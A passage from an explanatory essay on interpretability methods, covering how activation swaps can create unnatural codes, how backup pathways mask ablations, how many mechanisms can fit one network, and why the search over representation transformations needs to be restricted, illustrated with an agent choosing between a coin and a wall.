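*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps easily have this effect. Suppose two codes always stay within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first code from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Only rectangles with sides parallel to the axes (or their equivalents in more dimensions) avoid this problem, because every value of one code can occur with every value of the other. Codes for a coin and a wall that always agree are about as far from this as possible, so any swap of one code between a "left" level and a "right" level produces a combination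 that the head has never received.

Changing codes and watching the actions can falsely confirm a hypothesis. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns inputs to class A or class B using three hidden units. Natural examples of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural example activates unit 3. They then made a common type of edit to examples of class B, adding the average difference between the two classes. The network's answer changed to A in both test cases, as expected, but in one of them the change came entirely from unit 3. An analyst who saw only the answer would conclude that the edit had triggered the network's usual way of recognising class A.

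An edit that produces an unnatural code is harmless for most purposes if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But an edit can seem harmless in one context and change the output in another, and nobody can test every context.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the edit to stay close to the average of natural codes that have the intended combination of values. In a simulation, this reduced the distance between edited and natural codes from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the swaps less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes a related approach, moving codes along the curved surface on which natural ones lie instead of in a straight line. Both approaches still need varied data. To learn what natural codes look like when the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right, someone has to build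 a level with that layout.

The same concern applies to the navigation experiments. Mini and colleagues chose the value 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze, and a weight of −50 is an even cruder change. Replacing channel values with those from another maze is safer because each value comes from a real run, although their combination with the remaining channels may still be unusual.

### Backup pathways

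Swapping a code that the policy uses can also leave its actions unchanged if another part of the network compensates. Researchers have studied this mostly in language models. In one common test, a model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" with the right name. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, certain components copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that when researchers removed these components, the contribution of a known set of backup components rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's margin in favour of the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Judged by the margin alone, the removed components would seem to matter very little. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensating link is already present in the intact model.

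*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two codes copy the same input and the output is 1 if either code is 1. Suppose the codes indicate that a coin is ahead and the output makes the agent jump. Setting one code to 0 when there is a coin changes nothing, because the other still triggers the jump, but setting one code to 1 when there is no coin makes the agent jump. Swapping in both directions is therefore worthwhile, as is swapping groups of codes as well as single ones. In the maze network, real cheese attracted the agent more reliably than edits to all 11 channels did, so the network probably has other pathways for the cheese.

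### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect result on the swap test may not identify a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per part. They also wrote two different algorithms for the task and looked for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. In 159 cases, involving both algorithms, swapping the neurons' values always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

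Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable parts in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The competing parts in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so it can matter which one an analyst reports.

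This is less of a problem for deciding between the coin and the wall. Both of Méloux and colleagues' algorithms give the same output for every input, whereas "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" lead to different actions when the coin and the wall are apart. Testing the network in levels that separate them can therefore rule out one of these goals, even if many accounts of its inner workings remain. It would still be uncertain where the network represents its target and how it would behave in untested situations.

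#### Restricting the search

The codes in a real network may not match single variables, so analysts often search for a transformation of the codes that makes the swaps work. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They demonstrated this on the name-completion task with untrained language models that had random weights. With a flexible enough transformation, 100% of swaps gave the predicted output.

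The analyst therefore has to limit the transformation before the test, for example to single codes or linear combinations. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so an untrained network makes a useful comparison. If disentanglement scores show that the coin and the wall each have their own code, on data where the two vary independently, the analyst can swap those codes directly without searching for a transformation.

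*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives conditions under which the high-level variables are unique up to simple changes such as relabelling. The network's low-level variables must influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor also needs "anchors", meaning some low-level variables that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. The analyst does not have to know which variables these are. If every neuron that responds to the coin also responded to the wall, the network would have no anchor for the coin, and the guarantee would not apply.
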